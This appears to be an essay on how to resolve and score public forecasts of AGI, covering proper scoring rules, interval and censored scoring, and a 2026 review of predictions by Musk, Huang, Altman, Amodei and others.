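The verdict on OpenAI's charter is the most open to dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that the evidence did not show that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That finding could also support a verdict of "undecidable". "Not met" seems better because the charter requires a high degree of autonomy as well as good results, and because the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover work that AI ought to be unusually good at.

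HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than humans at everything, so cost alone is enough to show that Astra does not yet meet it, though prices may fall quickly. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

The weaker Metaculus question is undecidable for a different reason. Its criteria were precise but are now outdated. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed in February 2026, with only the Atari game left. But he credited a different model for each of the three, and the question requires one system to pass all four. The question also requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which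 nobody outside the companies can confirm for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The Loebner Prize standard is also hard to apply. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Several prominent people and organisations said in 2026 that AGI already existed, mostly by undemanding definitions. Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes two early examples. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "AGI is here, now", though it called the definition "elusive" and meant agents that can work through long tasks. Sequoia expected agents to do a full day's expert work reliably only by 2028, which seems inconsistent with already having AGI in the charter's sense. About two weeks later, a Comment in *Nature* concluded that "the long-standing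 problem of creating AGI has been solved". It defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and appealed to Alan Turing's view that conversation is a fair test of intelligence.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known claims that AGI has been achieved. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI would be able, within five to twenty years, to start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026). He added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Few researchers accept this definition, since an AI could build a briefly valuable company without having anything like the full range of human abilities.

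At Astra's launch in September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more careful. He predicted that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (full remark in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's official account listed test results and did not use the term. Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining it. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had supplied the chips that trained Astra (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang's interest in the claim is a good reason to want a definition from him, though it doesn't make the claim false.

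Gary Marcus objected within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and as calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize took a similar position on its own test. "We are not claiming that it is AGI," the foundation wrote, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

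Another critic, the economist Basil Halperin, looked for practical evidence. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had asked an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to move his old playlists to another music service. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He also suggested watching real interest rates (rates after inflation), which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. Rates had risen since 2021, but not by nearly enough to suggest growth of 10% a year, and Astra's release barely moved them. Interest rates are useful evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but they can't show whether a system meets a definition based on cognitive ability, which might happen well before growth picks up.

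Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk have made the larger claim that the "singularity" has been reached or is under way. The word usually means the point at which machines far surpass people and progress is beyond human control or prediction. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that neither man had defined it and tested the claim against the usual meanings. People can still switch AI systems off, and they have not merged with machines through brain implants, one meaning associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Another meaning is I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Marcus called the idea that AI had reached that level laughable, and judged that AI could do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Since Altman and Musk gave no definition, a scorer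 can't mark their claims false under every possible meaning, but Marcus is right that they are false under the established ones.

### Moving the bar and borrowing someone else's

Moving the bar means changing the criteria for a forecast after seeing the results. Sceptics raise it when AI passes a test they had set and they decide that the test never mattered. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* repeats an old joke in the field that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Forecasters can also lower the bar by replacing a demanding definition with one that current systems already meet.

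Huang has used at least two definitions. In 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years, according to iwirednews' *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI is here — sort of* (2026). In 2026 he accepted Fridman's test of a billion-dollar company, and six months later he named no test. His 2023 forecast should be judged by his 2023 definition. That may well work in his favour, because the earlier definition is easier to meet.

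Forrester accuses Marcus of raising the bar for AGI. Marcus and 32 others wrote the framework that sets the bar at a well-educated adult, but he judged Astra by the ten tasks from his bet, one of which is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. The accusation is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks before the framework appeared, and long before Astra, so he did not invent them to avoid conceding. But he himself describes them as suited to AI that is at least as good as the best human, and very few well-educated adults could write that screenplay. The list is a reasonable answer to people who announce the singularity, but it is too strict for someone who claims only AGI. Marcus would have done better to judge that claim by the framework, which Astra probably also fails.

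Forrester's declaration has a similar weakness. To its credit, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, and it expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030. Its general definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, but its first stage requires only that the software be competent in one domain under close supervision. Astra may therefore have reached the first stage without meeting the general definition.

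Some apparent cases of moving the bar come from careless reporting. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. But Semafor's article about the test, published when the best models scored below 1%, was titled *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Readers who remembered that title might feel cheated when a model reached 99.9% and ARC Prize still did not call it AGI. It is also fair to write a harder test once AI has passed the old one, as long as the new test applies only to new forecasts and the record still shows that AI passed the old one.

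The other common error is to hold forecasters to a definition they did not use. If no robot can assemble the model Ferrari by July 2027, that will count against people who predicted an early date on Metaculus's stronger question, but not against Amodei, whose definition covers only work that someone could do through a computer. Likewise, Musk gets no credit if a system passes the SAT and finishes an Atari game. A critic who thinks a forecaster's definition is silly should say so, but that objection does not change the verdict on the forecast.

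This error often begins with a wrong attribution. The Next Web attributed the phrase "generally smarter than humans" to OpenAI's charter, but it comes from the company's other, looser definition. Anyone who relied on that attribution would judge OpenAI by a standard that nobody can check. Roytburg wrote that Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Fridman proposed that test, but Huang accepted it, so this mistake matters less.

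### Forecasts that came without a definition

Many public forecasts use "AGI" with no explanation. Rejecting all of them would reward vagueness, and choosing whichever definition gives the most interesting result would be worse. A workable rule is:

1. Use the definition that the speaker had most recently given or accepted before making the forecast.
2. If there isn't one, use the definition that the speaker's organisation had published by then.
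3. If neither exists, choose a low bar and a high bar before looking at the evidence. The well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues is a suitable low bar, and Amodei's powerful AI a suitable high one.
4. Call the forecast false if AI misses the low bar by the deadline and true if it clears the high one. Anything in between is undecidable, and stays in the record without counting as a success or a failure.

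We also shouldn't read any forecast as predicting something that had already happened when the speaker made it. Musk, for example, can't have meant in April 2024 that AI would know more facts than any one person by the end of 2025, because chatbots already did.

For Huang's post about Astra, the first step leads back to the definition based on a billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that this remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. By that definition, Huang's claim is unproven. But his post praised a model and did not mention companies, so its link to the definition is weak, and the record should state that the scorer supplied the definition.

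It also matters who chooses the definition. On Manifold, a prediction market, a user called RemNi created a series of questions about AGI, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and later deleted the account. A moderator then had to decide whether "AGI" in these questions meant an AI that could replace a remote worker or one that could pass an extreme Turing test. The moderator disclosed heavy bets against AGI arriving in the next few years, expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, and leaned towards the Turing test to avoid suspicion of bias. This was honest, but the bets still influenced the moderator, towards the definition less favourable to those bets. It would have been better to give the decision to someone with no bets on the outcome.

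## Scoring a forecast with numbers

Once a scorer has settled the event, the deadline and the definition, they need only the probability and the outcome to score a forecast. A verdict of true or false ignores the probability, so someone who gave AGI a 99% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 gets the same verdict as someone who gave it 51%. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the probability and the outcome into a penalty, which is larger for confident misses than for cautious ones.

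### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", meaning that they announced whatever would score well instead of what they expected. If *p* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is

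(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and the worst possible one has a score of 1. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Scores from older work may therefore need halving.

The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

The unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% costs one bit whatever happens, and the penalty rises by one bit each time the probability given to the actual outcome halves. For an event that did not happen, the two rules give:

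| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 6% | 0.004 | 0.09 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%. A forecaster who honestly gives 17% averages 0.72 points per roll, but one who exaggerates the odds against a six by giving 5% averages 0.80.

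A little algebra shows why it doesn't pay under the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but announces *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the log score, the expected penalty is −*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is also smallest when *p* equals *q*. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between *p* and *o* lacks this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out that a forecaster facing that penalty does best to announce 100% for anything more likely than not and 0% for anything less likely.

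The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme forecasts. Moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the log penalty by about 0.01 bits if the event happens and raises it by 3.3 bits if it doesn't. The same change raises the Brier score for a miss by only 0.02. Under the log score, a 100% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets an infinite penalty. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

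Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, relate the difference between the Brier and log scores to decisions. Suppose each user of a forecast acts only if the probability is above some threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly or fail to act. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. A government that would start preparing for AGI at a probability of 1% needs forecasters who can tell 1% from 0.01%, but those two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score. The Brier score is safer, though, when the scorer has to infer the probability from a vague statement. Reading the statement as 99% instead of 98% raises the log penalty for a miss by one bit, and the Brier penalty by 0.02.

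Both scores measure more than calibration. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10, because the probabilities were high on most of the wet occasions and low on the dry ones. A person who gives every AI milestone the same middling probability may make well-calibrated forecasts that are of little use, because they don't distinguish likely milestones from unlikely ones.

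### Greenblatt's credit against Amodei

Greenblatt estimated that he had beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit" on the 90%-of-code forecast. That figure is the difference between their log scores. He did not publish the calculation, and because he had predicted only that the event wouldn't happen, he was imagining the probabilities he would have given. But the article for Redwood Research contains enough to roughly reconstruct the calculation.

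Greenblatt read Amodei's words as a 65% chance within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. Assume that a rival gave the event 20%, leaving 80%. Amodei's penalty is −log₂ 0.35, or 1.51 bits, and the rival's is −log₂ 0.80, or 0.32 bits. The rival therefore gains

log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

The 20% is an assumption, but changing it has little effect on the answer. A rival who gave 30% would have gained exactly one bit, and one who gave 0% would have gained 1.5. "A little over 1 bit" therefore suggests that Greenblatt had in mind a probability somewhat below 30%. He may instead have compared whole distributions of dates, which would give a slightly different figure.

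A gain in bits also measures how strongly the outcome supports one forecast over another. Gneiting and Raftery explain that I. J. Good called this difference the weight of evidence in 1952. A gain of 1.2 bits means that the outcome was 2.3 times as probable under the rival's forecast as under Amodei's. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by 2.3 to 1, a small advantage. Ten such gains on unrelated questions would raise the odds to about 3,900 to 1.

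### Scoring a date, an amount or a range

Many forecasters give a date or an amount instead of a probability. If the date or amount is a median, a suitable penalty is the absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

Quantile loss scores a forecast of any percentile. For a forecast *x* of the percentile *α* (0.5 for the median, 0.9 for the 90th percentile) and an outcome *t*, the loss is *α*(*t* − *x*) if the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − *α*)(*x* − *t*) if it is below. For a median, the loss is half the absolute error. For a 90th percentile, an outcome one year later than the forecast produces nine times the loss of an outcome one year earlier, because the forecaster claimed that a later date was unlikely.

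Absolute error is a poor way to compare forecasts in different units, or forecasts of quantities that grow multiplicatively. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

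Ratios make it possible to compare errors in different units, such as $14.4 billion and 1.4 percentage points. Revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, while the forecast for public concern was 3.2 times the outcome. The error about public concern was proportionally larger, though Epoch AI was most struck by the one about revenue. Using ratios also has a theoretical basis. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, note that quantile loss still favours honest forecasts if the scorer first takes logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, which turns ratios into differences.

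For dates, the simplest ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted one. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, and AI's share of merged code at Anthropic was still below 90% in May 2026, 14 months after he spoke, the wait was already more than three times the predicted one. The AI Futures Project uses the inverse ratio to grade *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025 through 2027. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario places 24 months away would take about 37 months.

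Such ratios are easy to understand but are not proper scores, because they don't account for how confident the forecaster was. They also penalize short forecasts heavily for small delays. An event forecast to happen in one month that takes two has a ratio of 2, the same as an event forecast to happen in ten years that takes twenty.

The obvious check on forecasts given as ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. Ranges given with 90% confidence should contain it about 90% of the time. A forecaster can cheat by making nine ranges in ten far too wide and the tenth far too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend the interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end.

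Suppose one person forecasts that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another says between 2027 and 2040. If it arrives in 2029, the narrow range scores 4 and the wide one 13, so the first forecaster does better because lower scores are better. If it arrives in 2032, the narrow range scores 24, which is its width of 4 plus a penalty of 20 for missing by one year, while the wide one still scores 13.

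### Carlini's exercise

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has tested how well people interested in AI choose such ranges. He was tired of confident claims that nothing could refute, such as that AI can never reason. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he asked his website's readers roughly 30 precise questions about 2027 and 2030. For half of the questions, readers gave the probability of an event, and for the rest they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to email participants every January until 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

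Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reviews readers' answers to a question about what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers answered with a range, so anyone who was unsure could have put "0 to 100" and been certain to be right. But they chose ranges so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer was. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI and mass unemployment and among those who thought language models were a fad.

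Carlini could show this before anyone knew the answers, because ranges that barely overlap can't all contain the same number. The pattern held on every question, which a shared mistaken assumption doesn't explain. A single question would have been weak evidence, because well-calibrated people who share such an assumption can all miss together. The exercise can't show which readers were overconfident, or whether they expected too much or too little of AI. The participants were also volunteers from one website.

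AI experts surveyed in 2016 did much better. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their 90% range had missed only once, when AI failed to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* in time. The comparison is rough, because Asterisk seems to treat the 352 experts as one forecaster. A range that combines many people's views is usually wider than one person's range, because it includes their disagreements.

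### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

A forecast of AGI by 2030 also has implications for 2026, so a scorer can start scoring it before 2030. For an event that has not happened yet, the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to its not happening by today (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026, *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*). Medical statisticians use the same score for patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this score is proper and that several common alternatives are not.

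Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 months and assumes a constant monthly chance until it arrives, which works out to about 2.8%. The probability that AGI has not arrived after *m* months is 0.5 to the power *m*/24, so the logarithmic penalty if it hasn't arrived by then is *m*/24 bits. The penalty is half a bit after 12 months without AGI and one bit after 24.

A sceptic who gave only 10% for the same 24 months, also spread evenly, would lose 0.08 bits over the first twelve and so lead the optimist by 0.42 bits. That is weak evidence in the sceptic's favour, about 1.3 to 1. If AGI arrived in the thirteenth month, the optimist would then lead by about 2.3 bits, having given that month nearly five times as much probability. Because optimists tend to lose a little each month and sceptics lose a lot when AGI arrives, a sceptic's lead after a year without AGI is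 a poor guide to who will be ahead in the end.

This result depends on assuming a constant monthly chance. Another forecaster might also give 50% within 24 months but only 10% within the first twelve, because they think the necessary computers won't be ready. A year without AGI would add 0.15 bits to their penalty, less than a third as much as with a constant monthly chance. Both forecasts have the same median, so forecasters should give at least one earlier percentile as well.

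Scorers can grade a median early too, by treating every date later than today as if it were today. As of early December 2026, a median of the end of 2025 for AGI is off by about eleven months, and the error grows until AGI arrives. Medians of 2030 and 2060 both have an error of zero so far, and their errors will stay equal until 2030. Taggart and colleagues show that this method works for medians and other percentiles but not for an average date, which depends on how late AGI might arrive in the slowest scenarios.

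Grading only the predictions that have come true, by how close their dates were, favors forecasters who always predict early dates. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that break down after about six months on average, along with several imaginary forecasters. After four months, about 21% of the products had broken down. Judged on those alone, the forecaster with the most information and the correct probabilities had a penalty of 0.32, while one with the same information who always predicted breakdowns too early had a penalty of only 0.24. When the researchers also counted the products that were still working, using a six-month cutoff, the accurate forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.23 against 0.28. Scoring AI forecasts only on milestones that have already arrived will favor early predictions in the same way.

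Prediction sites face the same problem because a question such as "AGI before 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day but as no only at the deadline. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question. If it stopped the average on the day of an early yes, people could gain by starting near 100%, because only a yes can end the question early, and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached. Metaculus removes this incentive by giving the remaining days a score of zero.

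### Forecasts that keep moving to next year

Some forecasters predict an event for next year, miss, and then predict it for the year after, as Musk has with AI smarter than any one human. How badly three misses in a row reflect on a forecaster depends on how confident each forecast was:

| Probability given each time | Chance of three misses | Total penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
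| 70% | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 34% | 1.5 |

The chance of three misses is the chance of one miss cubed. This holds even if the three years are related, provided the forecaster made each prediction after the previous one had failed and so could take that failure into account. If two predictions cover the same months, a scorer must not multiply their chances of a miss, because that would count the same uneventful months twice.

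Three misses nearly refute a forecaster who said 90% each time, but they are an ordinary result for one who said 30%. If the forecaster gave no probability, we can't tell from the misses which of the two they meant. A supporter who argues after the third miss that "next year" always meant only 30% is choosing the probability to fit the result.

A predicted date that slips by a year every year does not prove bad calibration. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each month, with a median of 24 months. After a year without AGI, the median is still 24 months away, so the predicted date has moved exactly one year later, although the forecaster has made no mistake and learned nothing new. A critic who only ever sees the date recede is looking at the cases in which the event has not happened yet, because the forecasts stop once it does.

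But this defence weakens as the wait gets longer. If the forecaster is right about the monthly chance, there is a 35% probability of waiting at least three years, 12.5% of waiting at least six and about 3% of waiting at least ten. A reasonable person would also begin to doubt the monthly chance. Unless other evidence pointed to faster progress, the predicted date should then slip by more than a year for each year that passes.

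A better test is to follow the forecaster's probability for a fixed date. If the monthly chance is constant, someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 24 months should give only 29% for the same deadline after twelve months without it. A forecaster who still says 50% should have new evidence that the event is more likely. Over many questions, a forecaster's probabilities for fixed dates should rise about as much as they fall. If they nearly always fall, the original ones were too high.

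The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their forecasts towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. Revising in both directions suggests that the two were responding to evidence, though it doesn't show that they responded by the right amount.

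### Single events, related questions and vague words

A score for one event is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Metaculus gives the example of a person who believes an event has an 80% chance. Forecasting 99% instead would earn them a better score if the event happens and a much worse one if it doesn't. After one event that happens, a forecaster who exaggerated is therefore ahead of one who was honest, and only a longer record will reverse the order.

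That record may have to be very long. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster gains an average of 0.03 bits per question, so it takes about 32 questions to gain one bit and more than 100 to reach odds of ten to one in their favor. No public figure has made 100 precise short-horizon forecasts about AI. We can use scores to identify someone who is confidently wrong several times, but not to rank two sensible forecasters who differ by ten percentage points.

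Questions about AI also tend to have related answers, so a forecasting record contains less evidence than it would if the questions were independent. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. Someone could do well on all five just by expecting fast progress in general. In its tournaments, Metaculus usually gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

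How a scorer groups related questions can change the result. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions that the AI Futures Project graded were about computing power. The project averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower figures because it considers computing power no more central than the other categories. This reason is sensible, and the choice made the project's own scenario look less accurate. Gneiting and Raftery state that different forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered exactly the same questions.

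No formula can recover a probability that the speaker never gave. The best a scorer can do is to choose the lowest and highest probabilities that the words could reasonably mean, calculate the score for both, and give a verdict only if it is the same at both ends. For the two halves of Amodei's forecast, with assumed probabilities for a rival, this gives:

| Amodei's forecast | Probability his words could mean | Rival's assumed probability | Rival's gain (bits) |
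|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of code within six months | 65% to 90% | 20% | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| "May" be essentially all code within twelve months | 20% to 60% | 30% | −0.2 to 0.8 |

On the six-month forecast, the rival wins at either end of the range, and only the margin is uncertain. On the twelve-month forecast, Amodei narrowly wins if "may" meant 20% and loses if it meant 60%, so the scorer should record the miss without ranking the two forecasters. "Probably" causes a similar problem in a series of forecasts. If it can mean anything from 55% to 90%, the chance of three misses in a row ranges from 9% down to 0.1%, so the misses could be bad luck or close to a refutation of the forecasts.

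## How dated forecasts of AGI have turned out

Almost every forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 failed, and most of those for the end of 2026 are about to fail. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are harder to dismiss, because AI progress in 2026 was faster than many careful forecasters expected.

### Musk's deadlines

Musk based his April 2024 forecast of AI "smarter than any one human" on computing power. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a longer quotation in which he estimated that hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold a year. When Logan Kilpatrick of Google asked him in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, Musk replied "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). Both forecasts were due by the end of 2025, and Musk gave no definition with either. For forecasts without a definition, the low bar is the well-educated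 adult used by Hendrycks and colleagues. AI in 2025 fell well short of that bar, so both forecasts were false.

In 2025 Musk became more precise and more confident. He said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure" (both quoted in Taylor's collection). That definition is also the best one to use for his Davos forecast of January 2026, which he worded similarly. As of early December 2026, AI doesn't meet it. GPT-6 Astra still loses what it has learned when a session ends, and AI companies still need human researchers. If "for sure" means 99%, the penalty for a miss is 6.6 bits, more than four times Amodei's penalty for his 65% forecast about code.

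On August 31, 2026, the software executive Guillermo Rauch wrote on X that people were running out of things AI couldn't do. Elon Musk replied that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Raj (2026), in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*, opens with a different quotation, "anything digital that humans can", which is a weaker claim. The next day Musk told a G20 event by video that AI would do all digital work on its own by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发*). Later that month he predicted that AI would outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

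| Date of statement | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025, "probably" | False |
| May 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | False |
| 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026, "for sure" | Not met, with weeks left |
| Late 2025 | AGI at his company xAI | Within a couple of years, perhaps 2026 | Open |
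| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | First date almost certainly missed |
| August 31, 2026 | Superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 1, 2026 | AI does all digital work on its own | End of 2027 | Open |
| Late September 2026 | AI ahead of people in every field | End of 2027 or 2028 | Open |

Marcus complains that Musk quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027, and that reporters repeat each new date without mentioning the old one. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million both times and got no reply. He is right about the dates, but the 2026 forecast is also stricter than the old one and much easier to test, since a single digital task at which people still beat AI would refute it. The deadline moved by 24 months in the 29 months between the two statements, so it was five months closer at the second statement than at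 the first. The clearest slip came within 2026. In January, the end of 2027 was the latest date Musk would allow, and by late September it was the earlier of two dates he gave.

### Other forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered in 2024 to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm capable of "proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as myself". A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Taylor marked this prediction false. In 2025, without mentioning HOC, Taelin predicted that AGI would "more likely than not" come in 2026.

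By Taelin's 2024 definition of AGI, his second forecast has come true, because AI models now write machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. It succeeded because that definition is unusually easy to meet, since few people would call a system AGI for proving theorems alone. Taelin may have meant something broader by AGI in 2025, so the record should note that the scorer used the definition from the earlier forecast.

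David Patterson, another forecaster on Taylor's list, used a much more demanding definition of AGI, "AI capable of doing all jobs". In 2025 he saw "zero chance" that it would not arrive by the end of 2026. Taken literally, that is a 100% forecast, and the log penalty for a miss is infinite. Even at 99.9%, the penalty would be about ten bits.

Patterson's forecast covers "all jobs", including manual ones, which alone makes it almost certain to miss. AI also falls short on office work. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave leading AI agents real assignments from working professionals, and the agents completed about one in four (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, said they built the test to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Astra and other newer models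 might do much better, but they would have to improve enormously for Patterson to be right.

The researcher known as Davidad guessed in 2025 that "the RSI loop on algorithms" would probably be closed by December 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods for building AI and the better AI then improves them further. A scorer would need to know what he meant by "closed". The guess is wrong if the loop has to run without people, but right if AI only has to contribute noticeably to its own improvement, as it now does.

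### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The commentator David Shapiro wrote in 2025, "ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed." ASI means artificial superintelligence, so the forecast requires AI to meet at least the high bar, powerful AI, by the end of 2027. "Confirmed" sounds like near certainty, though no event had confirmed the forecast when he wrote it.

Sam Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, that hasn't happened yet. In an interview with *TIME* in September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen." He revised his view openly but gave neither a date nor a probability. Marcus objects that in the summer of 2025 Altman said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. That may have been an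 exaggeration, but it doesn't contradict what Altman told *TIME*, because AI could match people with PhDs and still be far from superintelligence.

OpenAI also has an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028. When its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the goal, he warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. A goal is weaker evidence of belief than a forecast, and OpenAI gave no probability.

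Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was "probably like 3-5 years away", which means between 2028 and 2030. His test is whether AI can invent important scientific hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". His examples were coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis and working out the theory of relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. So AI's successes in 2026 at proving other people's conjectures don't count towards his forecast.

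Two forecasters gave probabilities that a scorer can use directly. In 2025, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years. The researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people more cheaply in most jobs, with more weight on jobs that carry more power. If 2028 ends without AGI, Legg will lose one bit under a logarithmic score and Critch will lose two.

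The journalist Kevin Roose predicted in 2025 that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. That has more or less come true, though Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" was hedged, and Huang's unhedged claim came from a chipmaker. Roose also predicted that, more broadly, people would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence, which is much harder to score.

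### What Anthropic predicted

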